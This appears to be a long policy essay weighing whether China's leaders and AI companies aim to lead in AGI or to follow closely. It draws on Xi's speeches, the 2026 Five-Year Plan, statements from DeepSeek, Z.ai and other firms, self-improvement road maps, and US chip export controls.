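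When the Politburo studied AI again that April, Xi called for China to win the advantage but said it first had to make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He conceded that the country still had weaknesses in theory and core technology, and told officials to face the gap squarely (正视差距) and redouble their efforts. He also told them to stress applications (突出应用导向), rely on Chinese technology, and concentrate on high-end chips and basic software.

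In April, Xi instructed officials to let applications guide AI development, to put chips and software first among the technologies to master, and to use basic research to get ahead. He did not mention AGI, as Chan and others have noticed. But he also told officials to face a gap and work twice as hard to close it, which suggests he is not content with second place. A few days later, he visited a centre for foundation models in Shanghai, where model developers share a building with the companies that apply their work. According to ECNS, he called AI "a young cause, and a cause for young people" during the visit.

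That July, Xi seemed to pull back. At a conference on cities, he complained that officials always proposed the same few kinds of projects: AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He asked whether every province had to develop these industries. People's Daily published the remark, so he evidently wanted local governments to hear it.

Xi was worried about provinces copying one another's investments, which had already produced too many car factories; he was not expressing doubt about AI. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer describes the same problem with computing, where local governments had rushed to build data centres without checking whether anyone needed them. A government would want to stop that whether it cared mainly about sensible industrial policy or wanted to gather scarce chips in a few places and build the world's best model.

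### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan, from 2021. He also sees military language in it, such as storming "heavily fortified positions".

The five-year plan's clause on AGI reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general AI". It comes at the end of a sentence encouraging work on agents, robots and models that handle several kinds of data. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post that quotes the Chinese sentence, complains that the drafters gave AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, translates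 the clause as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese sentence quoted in the post has no word for "actively".

The State Council had already used the same term for AGI once in a 2017 plan, so Trivium China's claim that the five-year plan was the first major national policy document to mention AGI needs a qualification. The five-year plan does have a higher status, because it guides the whole government, while the 2017 plan covered one field.

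Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, compares the plan with the Government Work Report of the same month, which doesn't mention AGI. She infers that Beijing considers AGI worth researching over several years, but not urgent enough for the annual list of tasks. She also thinks the clause is the closest the plan comes to AGI. However, in a box on brain science, the drafters say they want scientists to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". This is a firmer instruction than "explore", but it is listed with research on brain health and neural activity, which is very different from the large language models that American companies are racing to improve.

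The drafters put AI first on a list of eight frontier sciences and technologies, ahead of quantum computing and nuclear fusion. Under AI they ask for high-performance chips, a reliable software base for them, new model architectures, and research on algorithms, including how to interpret what models do. They also want more efficient training methods and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". These requests clearly support frontier research. But American companies had been running very large clusters for some time by 2026, and a government in a hurry to match them would probably have ordered construction instead of studies.

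MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China will use "extraordinary measures" in its bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other cutting-edge fields. In EUCLERA's translation of the plan, the "unconventional measures" apply more narrowly, to chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The plan covers AI in the next section, without that phrase. The drafters reserved their most forceful language for things that China has trouble buying or making, and the measures help AI models only indirectly, through better chips and software.

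According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), Chinese leaders have pressed AI labs much harder to use domestic hardware than to change their use of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If the leaders wanted Chinese labs to find their own way to the frontier, they might have objected to distillation by now.

#### Where the commanding heights are

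English summaries often quote the plan's phrase about commanding heights. The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions, for example, says China aims to "seize the commanding heights" of science. The Central Committee used the phrase in two relevant places in its Recommendations, and the plan has matching passages for both.

Two passages share a metaphor. The general one is 抢占科技发展制高点, "seize the commanding heights of scientific and technological development", and the one about AI is 抢占人工智能产业应用制高点, "seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications". EUCLERA's English translation loses the metaphor by rendering them as a "dominant position of technological development" and "strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

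In 2018 Xi placed AI's commanding heights in its core technologies. By 2026 the Party had placed them in industry, in a chapter that carries out the AI+ plan. This is probably the best official evidence that China is competing for something other than the top model. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly concludes that Beijing is putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. The change shouldn't be exaggerated, though, because the general passage covers all of science and technology, including AI models, and both passages use the verb "seize".

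The plan also contains a phrase that seems to accept less than first place. It calls for China to secure "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields". The Central Committee's version is 并跑领跑, "running alongside and running in front". No other recent official phrase gives more support for staying close behind, but this one applies to science in general, and the goal is for China to be in the front group in more fields by 2030 than it is now.

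The plan has 20 main indicators for 2030, and none of them measures AI models. The closest are growth in research spending of more than 7 percent a year and a rise in the core digital industries from 10.5 to 12.5 percent of the economy. Officials could still be in trouble if Chinese models slip further behind, because a goal can matter to Beijing without having an indicator. Advanced chips have no indicator either, and Beijing clearly wants those badly.

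Meicen Sun, a scholar interviewed for the MIT FutureTech piece, says the mood among Chinese science policymakers has changed. Five years earlier, she says, they still felt that they were catching up and didn't want to be "too far behind the US". If she is right, officials around 2021 had something like a close follower's attitude, which came from a sense of weakness that has since faded.

### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

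Xi first attended the World AI Conference in person in July 2026 (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he presented AI as a successor to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and said it was "moving from the digital world into the physical world". He wanted all industries to benefit from it. He also recommended open source and said that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", never one country's "solo performance".

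Xi didn't mention AGI in the speech or express any wish for China to have the best models. Most of the Chinese achievements he cited were products and industries, including smart home devices and intelligent manufacturing. He also promised that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes over five years and let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system.

Some of his remarks hint that he takes more powerful AI seriously. He asked how people should live with machines that think, and the Chinese is slightly more vivid than the official English. The question begins "when machines begin to think" (当机器开始思考) in the version edited by the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). He also said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should keep improving their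 measures to "forestall loss of control". He would have had little reason to include these remarks if he saw AI as just another factory tool, though they don't amount to a forecast of AGI.

The speech is weaker evidence about whether China is racing than Xi's rank would suggest. He was speaking to foreign officials at the launch of a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai, and asking them to join in. DigiChina described the conference as a venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative to the American model of AI development, and Vaid also read the speech as a challenge to American dominance. Talk of beating the United States would have undermined that pitch. Xi's criticism of countries that overstretch "the national security concept" was presumably about American export controls, and that criticism would help China whether it hoped to lead or just to keep buying chips.

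The Shanghai speech is better evidence of the kind of influence Xi wants. He would like other governments to use Chinese AI, train their officials in China and write common rules with Chinese help. In an April 2025 speech to the Politburo, he had talked about gaps, chips and advantage. The speeches don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the Shanghai one would underestimate how competitive Xi is.

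### Wanting to lead without aiming for AGI first

Since 2017, China's top leaders have repeatedly called for leadership in AI or in a wider set of technologies that includes it. They called for first-mover advantage in 2017 and the commanding heights in 2018, and Xi called for advantage again in 2025. These calls appear in high-ranking texts, most of them instructions to China's own officials, who would have no use for empty boasting. People who think China wants to lead are right about its leaders' stated aims.

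None of these texts sets a goal of reaching AGI before the United States. Where the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, does appear, officials are to study its theory, attach importance to it or explore paths towards it. Chan observes that Chinese policy documents give timetables for adopting AI but not for an explosive leap in its capabilities. The Trump administration's AI plan, by contrast, aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Chorzempa compares that wording with Beijing's wish to win the "strategic initiative", which a country can have without dominating others.

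China's leaders have also shifted their focus from leading in theory and core technology towards leading in the use of AI in industry. But they have never stopped asking for basic research, so it is hard to argue that they care only about applications. Self-reliance has been part of the goal throughout, and it became more urgent after American export controls began in 2022.

No text in this record endorses staying second. Ding's promise of restraint and the Central Committee's "running alongside" come closest, but neither calls for letting another country go first or includes Huang Ping's idea that "not losing" would be a win. Xi rejected following on principle long before ChatGPT. In 2014 he told a gathering of China's leading scientists that the country couldn't become a technological vassal of others, forever walking in their footsteps.

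### What silence can prove

Governments don't publish all their goals, and Mao's public remarks about the atom bomb were a very poor guide to China's intentions. He called it a paper tiger in 1946 and kept playing down its importance in later years, but in January 1955 he and other leaders decided to build one. The programme stayed secret until shortly before the 1964 test.

Chan doubts that something similar is happening with AGI. If Beijing wanted to hide its interest, he argues, it would presumably stop company founders from talking about AGI all the time. Instead, the government uses the term too. A state think tank under the industry ministry discussed AGI openly in a January 2026 report, and institutes with 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) in their names operate in Beijing, Chongqing and Hefei. This is a good argument against a policy of total secrecy, but it is less persuasive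 against the possibility that the government talks freely about AGI research and hides only how urgently it wants results.

Leaving AGI out of a single speech is only weak evidence against a secret sprint to build it. As a rough calculation, suppose a government secretly sprinting for AGI would leave it out of a speech like Xi's 90 percent of the time, and a government with no interest in AGI would always leave it out. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the speech should then lower the probability they give to a secret sprint from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

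The lack of any call for a sprint in published domestic instructions is stronger evidence. A sprint on the American scale would need huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and the cooperation of companies whose engineers publish papers and change jobs. Provincial leaders would need to know which projects to favour, and state banks which losses to tolerate. Some of these orders could stay secret, but the whole effort would be hard to run without leaving traces in plans and budgets. The public orders tell officials to pool computing power, support Chinese chips and use AI in industry.

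The lack of any text endorsing second place is even harder to interpret, because one would expect it whether or not Beijing had quietly settled for second. Xi has built much of his authority on the promise of national rejuvenation, so he could hardly tell China's scientists that second place was good enough. Officials who privately thought it was would still write plans about leading, but might approve smaller budgets.

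## What Chinese AI companies are trying to build

China's leaders have asked officials to explore paths towards AGI, but several heads of Chinese AI companies say they intend to build it. These statements are weak evidence of what the companies want, because talk of AGI also helps them recruit researchers and raise money. How they use their staff and money is better evidence.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng has spoken of AGI as DeepSeek's goal for years, and he can now spend far more on it. On 25 June 2026 the company promised to "at least double the size of every department" and told applicants that "humanity is on the eve of AGI", according to Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*. In September it advertised another 150 engineering jobs, as Liu reports in *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*. Many of those jobs involve keeping services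 running rather than research. An analysis in The Strategist of the June vacancies similarly found that DeepSeek was changing from a research lab into a commercial developer, while also investing more in frontier models.

DeepSeek closed its first round of outside investment in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, according to an article that Sinocism (2026) translated. Jiang argues that this keeps him firmly in charge, so investors who want quick profits will find it hard to change his plans (*How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). Fan and Li report that DeepSeek's managers had told investors that research would come before short-term sales (*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, 2026). Liang's investment was hardly a sacrifice, since the round more than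 doubled his fortune to $36 billion, but he could have kept his money and let outsiders buy a larger share.

The fullest account of his thinking is a leaked transcript of a four-hour online meeting with those investors. Liang has not confirmed it, and Bloomberg had not verified it when Fan and Li wrote their report. But they also report that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round in July, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. This suggests at least some of the transcript is genuine.

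In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang says the main obstacle to AGI is continual learning. Today's models largely stop learning when their training ends, and he wants models that keep learning as they work. He admits that nobody has found a method that really works. He also says each new DeepSeek model is meant first to help the company build the next one, and only second to be useful to everyone else. For now, he adds, AI helps build new models only by working alongside people.

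This is an unusual plan for a company that wants to follow. But Liang also says that the search for continual learning, which he compares to a lucky dip, takes few chips and few full-time staff. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing high-quality examples for models to learn from. American labs had started on that earlier and with more money. By his account, then, much of DeepSeek's labour goes into catching up, and its most ambitious project uses few resources.

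Liang does not seem to be in a hurry either. He apparently wants AGI very much but thinks there is plenty of time to get there. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, notes that his researchers rarely work overtime and can spend about half their time on their own projects. Liang expects the United States to keep its advantage in capability for now, while China drives down the price of AI.

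### The other developers

In early 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's ultimate goal and gave a commercial reason. According to ChinaTalk, he said that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so machines that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. That September he raised the goal to superintelligence and described a final stage in which AI improves itself.

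Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, described more ordinary work in a discussion at a Beijing conference on 10 January 2026 (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). He said Alibaba built one size of Qwen because phone makers asked for it, and added Korean after Korean friends complained that the model didn't understand a word. Qwen now covers 119 languages and dialects. Lin also said that meeting delivery commitments used up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research on the next generation. Wu may well want superintelligence, but the needs of Alibaba's cloud customers seem to shape much of his engineers' work.

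The start-up founders speak more like Liang. By early 2025 Moonshot's Yang Zhilin had called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". MiniMax's Yan Junjie had compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's gruelling retreat of 1934 and 1935, which suggests he didn't expect to get there soon. At the January 2026 conference Yang said, quoting a conversation with his own chatbot, that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

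ByteDance set up a team called Seed Edge in early 2025 for long-term research on AGI. In April 2026 it reportedly hired Guo Daya from DeepSeek for up to 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year (Wang, 2026, *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*). The salary suggests that ByteDance badly wants better models, but it might have hired Guo either to make new discoveries or to learn how DeepSeek made its own.

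Tencent's best-known researcher, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI and argues that AI has entered a "second half". In the first half, researchers looked for methods to solve separate tasks, such as translating or playing Go. He thinks general methods now exist and the harder task is finding the right problems (Sun, 2026). This view suits Tencent, which can put AI into WeChat without having the best model. Tencent also invested 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek, so it will profit if Liang succeeds.

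Not every Chinese AI company has been trying to build AGI. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, said that the most powerful AI of the time was "far from AGI" and that nobody knew how to build it. Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, had backed away from building foundation models by early 2025. That fits Lee's emphasis on applications, but money may also have been a reason, since training large models is very expensive for a start-up.

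### Original research

Some Chinese labs have developed new methods instead of waiting for others to prove them, which suggests they aren't content to follow. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a language model stores about text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory for each user. This technique and DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design cut the cost of running models so much that they set off a price war among Chinese developers, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

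Moonshot both borrows methods and invents its own. It trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, using Muon, a method an American researcher had published in 2024 for adjusting a model during training. Yang said Muon doubled how much the model learned from each piece of text. Training at that size tended to become unstable, so Moonshot developed a fix called QK-Clip.

Yang also presented Kimi Linear, a design for future models. A standard model compares each new word with all the words before it, which gets very slow in long documents. Kimi Linear replaces much of this comparison with a running summary. Yang claimed it was six to ten times faster than the standard design and, for the first time, better on long tasks.

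Most of these inventions make models cheaper to train or run, which is useful whether or not a lab is racing to lead. But they are hard to explain if Chinese labs were simply waiting for American labs to develop new methods first.

Yao Shunyu said in January that Chinese researchers still prefer safe problems. He expects Chinese teams to reproduce a technique within months once somebody has shown that it works, but he expects few to take on long-term memory or continual learning, because nobody knows whether those problems can be solved. By that standard, DeepSeek's interest in continual learning is a bigger departure from following other labs than its cheaper models are, though DeepSeek has not yet produced a method that works.

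### The turn to self-improving AI

In 2026 several Chinese companies began to talk about recursive self-improvement. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told officials and investors at a state-backed forum in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). In June, Anthropic announced that it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement.

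Z.ai has made the boldest promises. In July its co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would concentrate for two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, an effort he called the Touch High Project (Mint, 2026). In the memo, quoted in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, he warned that "anything short of the summit is failure". Tang also wanted AI agents to manage large engineering projects, and promised to spend billions of dollars on safety, including research into how AI makes decisions. The Economist had presented Tang as an advocate of fast following, but the memo suggests that he wants Z.ai to lead.

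In September Z.ai said it would spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising on its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That is somewhat less than $3 billion. The announcement is better evidence of Z.ai's plans than a slogan, because a listed company can get into trouble for misleading its investors. But Z.ai would have had to pay for its next models anyway, and the company did not give a separate figure for the self-training system.

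*Early Echoes of Self-Evolution*, an article by MiniMax researchers, says that MiniMax 2.7 could already update its memory and build complex skills while it ran experiments in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It says the lessons from those experiments then fed back into the model's own learning. In August 2026 DeepSeek developed a "harness", software that lets a model run code and use other programs over many steps. A harness makes it easier to give research work to an AI, but it doesn't make the AI improve itself.

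#### The five stages

On 17 September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The paper divides the path to recursive self-improvement into five stages, according to how much of the process the AI controls. The table describes each stage, with an invented example of a model that writes code.

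| Stage | What the AI controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | It carries out an improvement procedure that engineers designed | It solves practice problems and trains on its correct solutions |
| 2. Strategy | It chooses how to upgrade itself | It decides that a different training method would help more |
| 3. Experience | It decides what new information or practice it needs | It finds that it is weak on databases and sets itself exercises |
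| 4. Deployment | It keeps adapting after its release | It learns from the tasks that customers give it |
| 5. Inherited improvement | It refines the methods used to improve AI | It rewrites its own training process, and its successor starts from the new version |

An AI system improves itself in this sense only if the improvement lasts beyond a single task and later systems inherit it. A chatbot that corrects its own answer doesn't qualify, because it may make the same mistake in the next conversation. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), by Chien-Ping Lu, describes the same five levels and notes an accompanying distinction between "structural" and "effective" recursion. Presumably a company could build the whole loop, with AI working on AI, without getting better models.

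The paper is a road map without dates. It presents software engineering as a relatively clear path, and robotics and scientific discovery as harder. It also calls for verified testing environments, so that developers can check that each update is safe and useful before releasing it.

One research team has estimated how much of its own work AI now does. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes the team's open model for mathematics and search, whose name suggests a link to Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Nine of the main contributors rated AI's independence in 11 kinds of task, from level 1 to level 5. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, where AI plans and carries out the work within limits that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms reached level 2, and no contributor rated either above 3. These ratings are the contributors' opinions of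 their own project, but they fit Liang's remark that AI helps his researchers and doesn't yet replace them.

In China, AI already does some of the work of building AI, but nobody there has demonstrated the fifth stage. Z.ai's fully self-training system is still a plan. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks American companies are still several months ahead and have more computing power.

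A company that expected recursive self-improvement to make a small lead decisive could hardly choose to be second. But the road map also gives more ordinary reasons to pursue self-improvement, such as shorter development cycles and lower labour and computing costs, which would appeal to a follower too. American labs had also made it a priority, so Chinese labs that take it up are partly following them.

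### How insiders rate their chances

At the January conference in Beijing, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang called this a dangerous question because, he said, speakers at such events aren't supposed to be discouraging about everything. When pressed for a number, he answered 20 percent and added that "twenty percent is already very optimistic".

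Yao thought the probability was "quite high", though he gave no figure. He said China copies discoveries quickly and often improves them, as it did with electric vehicles. But he said China would need to make its own lithography machines, which print the patterns on advanced chips, and to win more business customers. It would also need more people willing to take very risky bets.

Tang gave no number either. In his talk that day, he had warned that China's open models might create a false impression of catching up, because the best American models are closed, and that "our gap might still be widening". He hoped that younger researchers who dare to take risks would change this.

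Lin's estimate is probably sincere, because the audience would have preferred optimism. But the speakers had some incentive to stress how far behind they were, and the moderator ended by calling for more money and chips for China's AGI industry. Lin's estimate was for any Chinese company, so he presumably gave Alibaba itself a smaller chance.

The questioner assumed that Chinese companies wanted to go from following to leading, and nobody on the panel disputed that. Some of the founders evidently think trying to lead is worthwhile even with a one-in-five chance of success. Others may expect that if they fail, they will still have a good model to sell. Liang told investors that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its existing models.

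### Whether the companies speak for China

DeepSeek, the company that talks most about AGI, relies mainly on its founder and private investors for money, so its ambitions are not strong evidence of Beijing's. The state has paid for some AI research, but its stake in DeepSeek is small. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put 1 billion yuan into the June funding round, about 2 percent of the total and a twentieth of what Liang contributed. Liang told the investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, since he was probably reassuring them that he would manage the company's finances carefully.

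Z.ai is closer to the state. It serves many government customers, and several state-led funds invested in it in March 2025. Two months earlier, its chief executive had helped chair the launch of a Bank of China programme to put 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) into AI over five years. The programme covers chips, robots, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as models. The skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate points out that state banks usually prefer safe, mature technologies to speculative research. The money shows that Beijing wants a large AI industry, but Beijing would probably have supported one whether or not Z.ai talked about AGI.

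The allocation of scarce chips could reveal more about Beijing's priorities. According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked minutes, Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang reportedly said those companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips" elsewhere. If officials had made DeepSeek the centre of a national AGI project, they would probably have given it priority for these chips.

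Liang's meetings with Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025 are weaker evidence. At the Xi meeting, hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD got the best seats. Official favour can also be brief. In 2013 then-premier Li Keqiang praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, for creating jobs, and some years later regulators cracked down on his company.

The Chinese state has used much of its considerable power over these companies to restrain them. A developer may wait several months for a licence to offer a chatbot to the public. In early 2025 officials reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Meta later agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Soon afterwards, in January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal, so moving abroad evidently doesn't put a company beyond Beijing's reach.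 These measures keep people and technology under Chinese control, which would make sense whether Beijing wanted to lead, follow closely or simply stop an American company from buying Chinese technology.

Beijing sometimes tells the labs what to build. After Anthropic released Mythos, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match the model, according to Mint. At other times the two sides want the same thing for different reasons. DeepSeek's cheap models serve the government's wish for affordable AI, as The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026) points out. But Liang cares much more about research than about customers, and officials can support him for his low prices without sharing his interest in AGI.

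The sector usually resembles open competition more than a national project. Companies hire away one another's researchers, and Tang said that Chinese models keep overtaking each other. Liang complained that China has far too many companies building foundation models, while the United States has perhaps three, so Chinese firms spread their resources thinly and duplicate work. A government determined to reach AGI first would have good reason to stop this. Liang expects only three or four serious Chinese competitors to survive, because the others will give up when they find that models earn little. If Beijing instead chose the survivors for their AGI research and gave them the chips, the companies' ambitions would be much better evidence of Beijing's own.

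## Whether second place is chosen or forced

Several Chinese AI founders want to lead and say they can't get enough chips to do it. If chips are the main obstacle, China's second place is forced. In that case, its labs would train the largest models they could if they had the hardware, and they turned to the cheap models and practical applications China is known for because they didn't have it.

The best evidence that second place is forced is how hard Chinese companies work to get chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington bars it from selling to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance,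 Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million weaker graphics cards that American rules permit, with a total list price of more than $35 billion.

Chinese developers also say directly that a lack of advanced chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Tencent spent less on equipment in 2025 than it had planned, and its managers blamed the supply of AI chips and denied any change of strategy. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint on China's AI progress".

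A chip shortage can also make staying second look like a choice, since a country that is unlikely to win gains little from racing. Officials who sincerely recommend cheaper, more practical AI might recommend something else if they had five times as many chips.

But a company can want more chips without trying to build the best model. ByteDance needs a great many just to answer its hundreds of millions of chatbot users. A chip shortage also can't explain why China was behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips freely until the month before. It may well explain why China hasn't caught up since.

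### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US government barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and DeepSeek used one of these designs to train the model behind its January 2025 success. The government banned these weaker chips too in October 2023.

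The 2023 rule also covered chips going to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It didn't expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies could rent chips in someone else's data centre, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs, to its export controls on China. By then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign-made units, according to Epoch AI.

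The policy then loosened for about a year. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and a formal rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists three conditions: sales to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, third-party laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them.

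Washington closed the rental route in November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round them through what BIS (2026) calls "remote computing arrangements" with data centres in third countries. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for its chips if it gives a Chinese company more computing power than a set threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which works out at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is far too few to train a frontier model. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for chips going to five countries, including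 Malaysia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. He presumably knows how much computing power Tencent and its competitors were renting abroad.

### Chips and memory, not electricity

Cheap electricity means China can afford to run less efficient chips, but it still has to make or buy them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, while a server full of real H100s needs around 1.3 per chip. People who expect China to win often point out that it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, as Qian notes.

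An AI chip combines a logic part, which does the arithmetic, with memory that feeds it data. China has trouble with both. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The memory, called high-bandwidth memory, limits China even more for now. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips, and China's main producer, CXMT, has only begun to do this in quantity.

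Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show how these problems compound. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's best current chip is also, on paper, nearly seven times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. In total computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia.

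Even this output depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind, which suits reading a prompt better than writing the reply. The rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Under a very optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still fewer than Nvidia will probably make in 2026.

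These figures leave out other Chinese AI chipmakers, such as Cambricon, and Huawei's skill at wiring large numbers of weak chips together. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard unit has 72. Huawei's chips are also slightly closer to Nvidia's in memory speed than in raw arithmetic. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably fall further behind in practice than their specifications suggest.

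This hurts training most. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In mid-2025 RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware. Chinese developers have since reported progress. Meituan, a food delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the plausibility of that claim as an open question.

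### Each side's share of the world's compute

At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That share, which excludes smuggled chips, had been falling, and each of the largest American cloud companies owned more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a different calculation, based on customs records and Chinese production, which suggests that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

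Smuggling is large enough to affect these shares. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's total. The true figure could be less than half or more than twice that estimate. Some of the smuggling shows up as a gap in trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

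Neither share includes what Chinese labs rented abroad, so both understate what the labs could use before November 2026. According to The Indian Express, a recent study found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips. Those chips could have been smuggled or rented. Either way, the labs with the best Chinese models seem to have had better hardware than the national totals imply.

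The gap between individual sites is even larger. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. Horinger should grow to 141,000 by early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Horinger may not be the largest site that a Chinese company uses, but no public estimate puts any site in China close to Colossus 2 in capacity.

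These numbers fit well with the view that China is second because it is forced to be. A lab can make up for some missing compute with clever design or by training on a stronger model's outputs. But a Chinese lab that wanted to attempt the world's largest training run in 2026 would have struggled to find anywhere to do it, even more so after 19 November.

### How much money reaches frontier models

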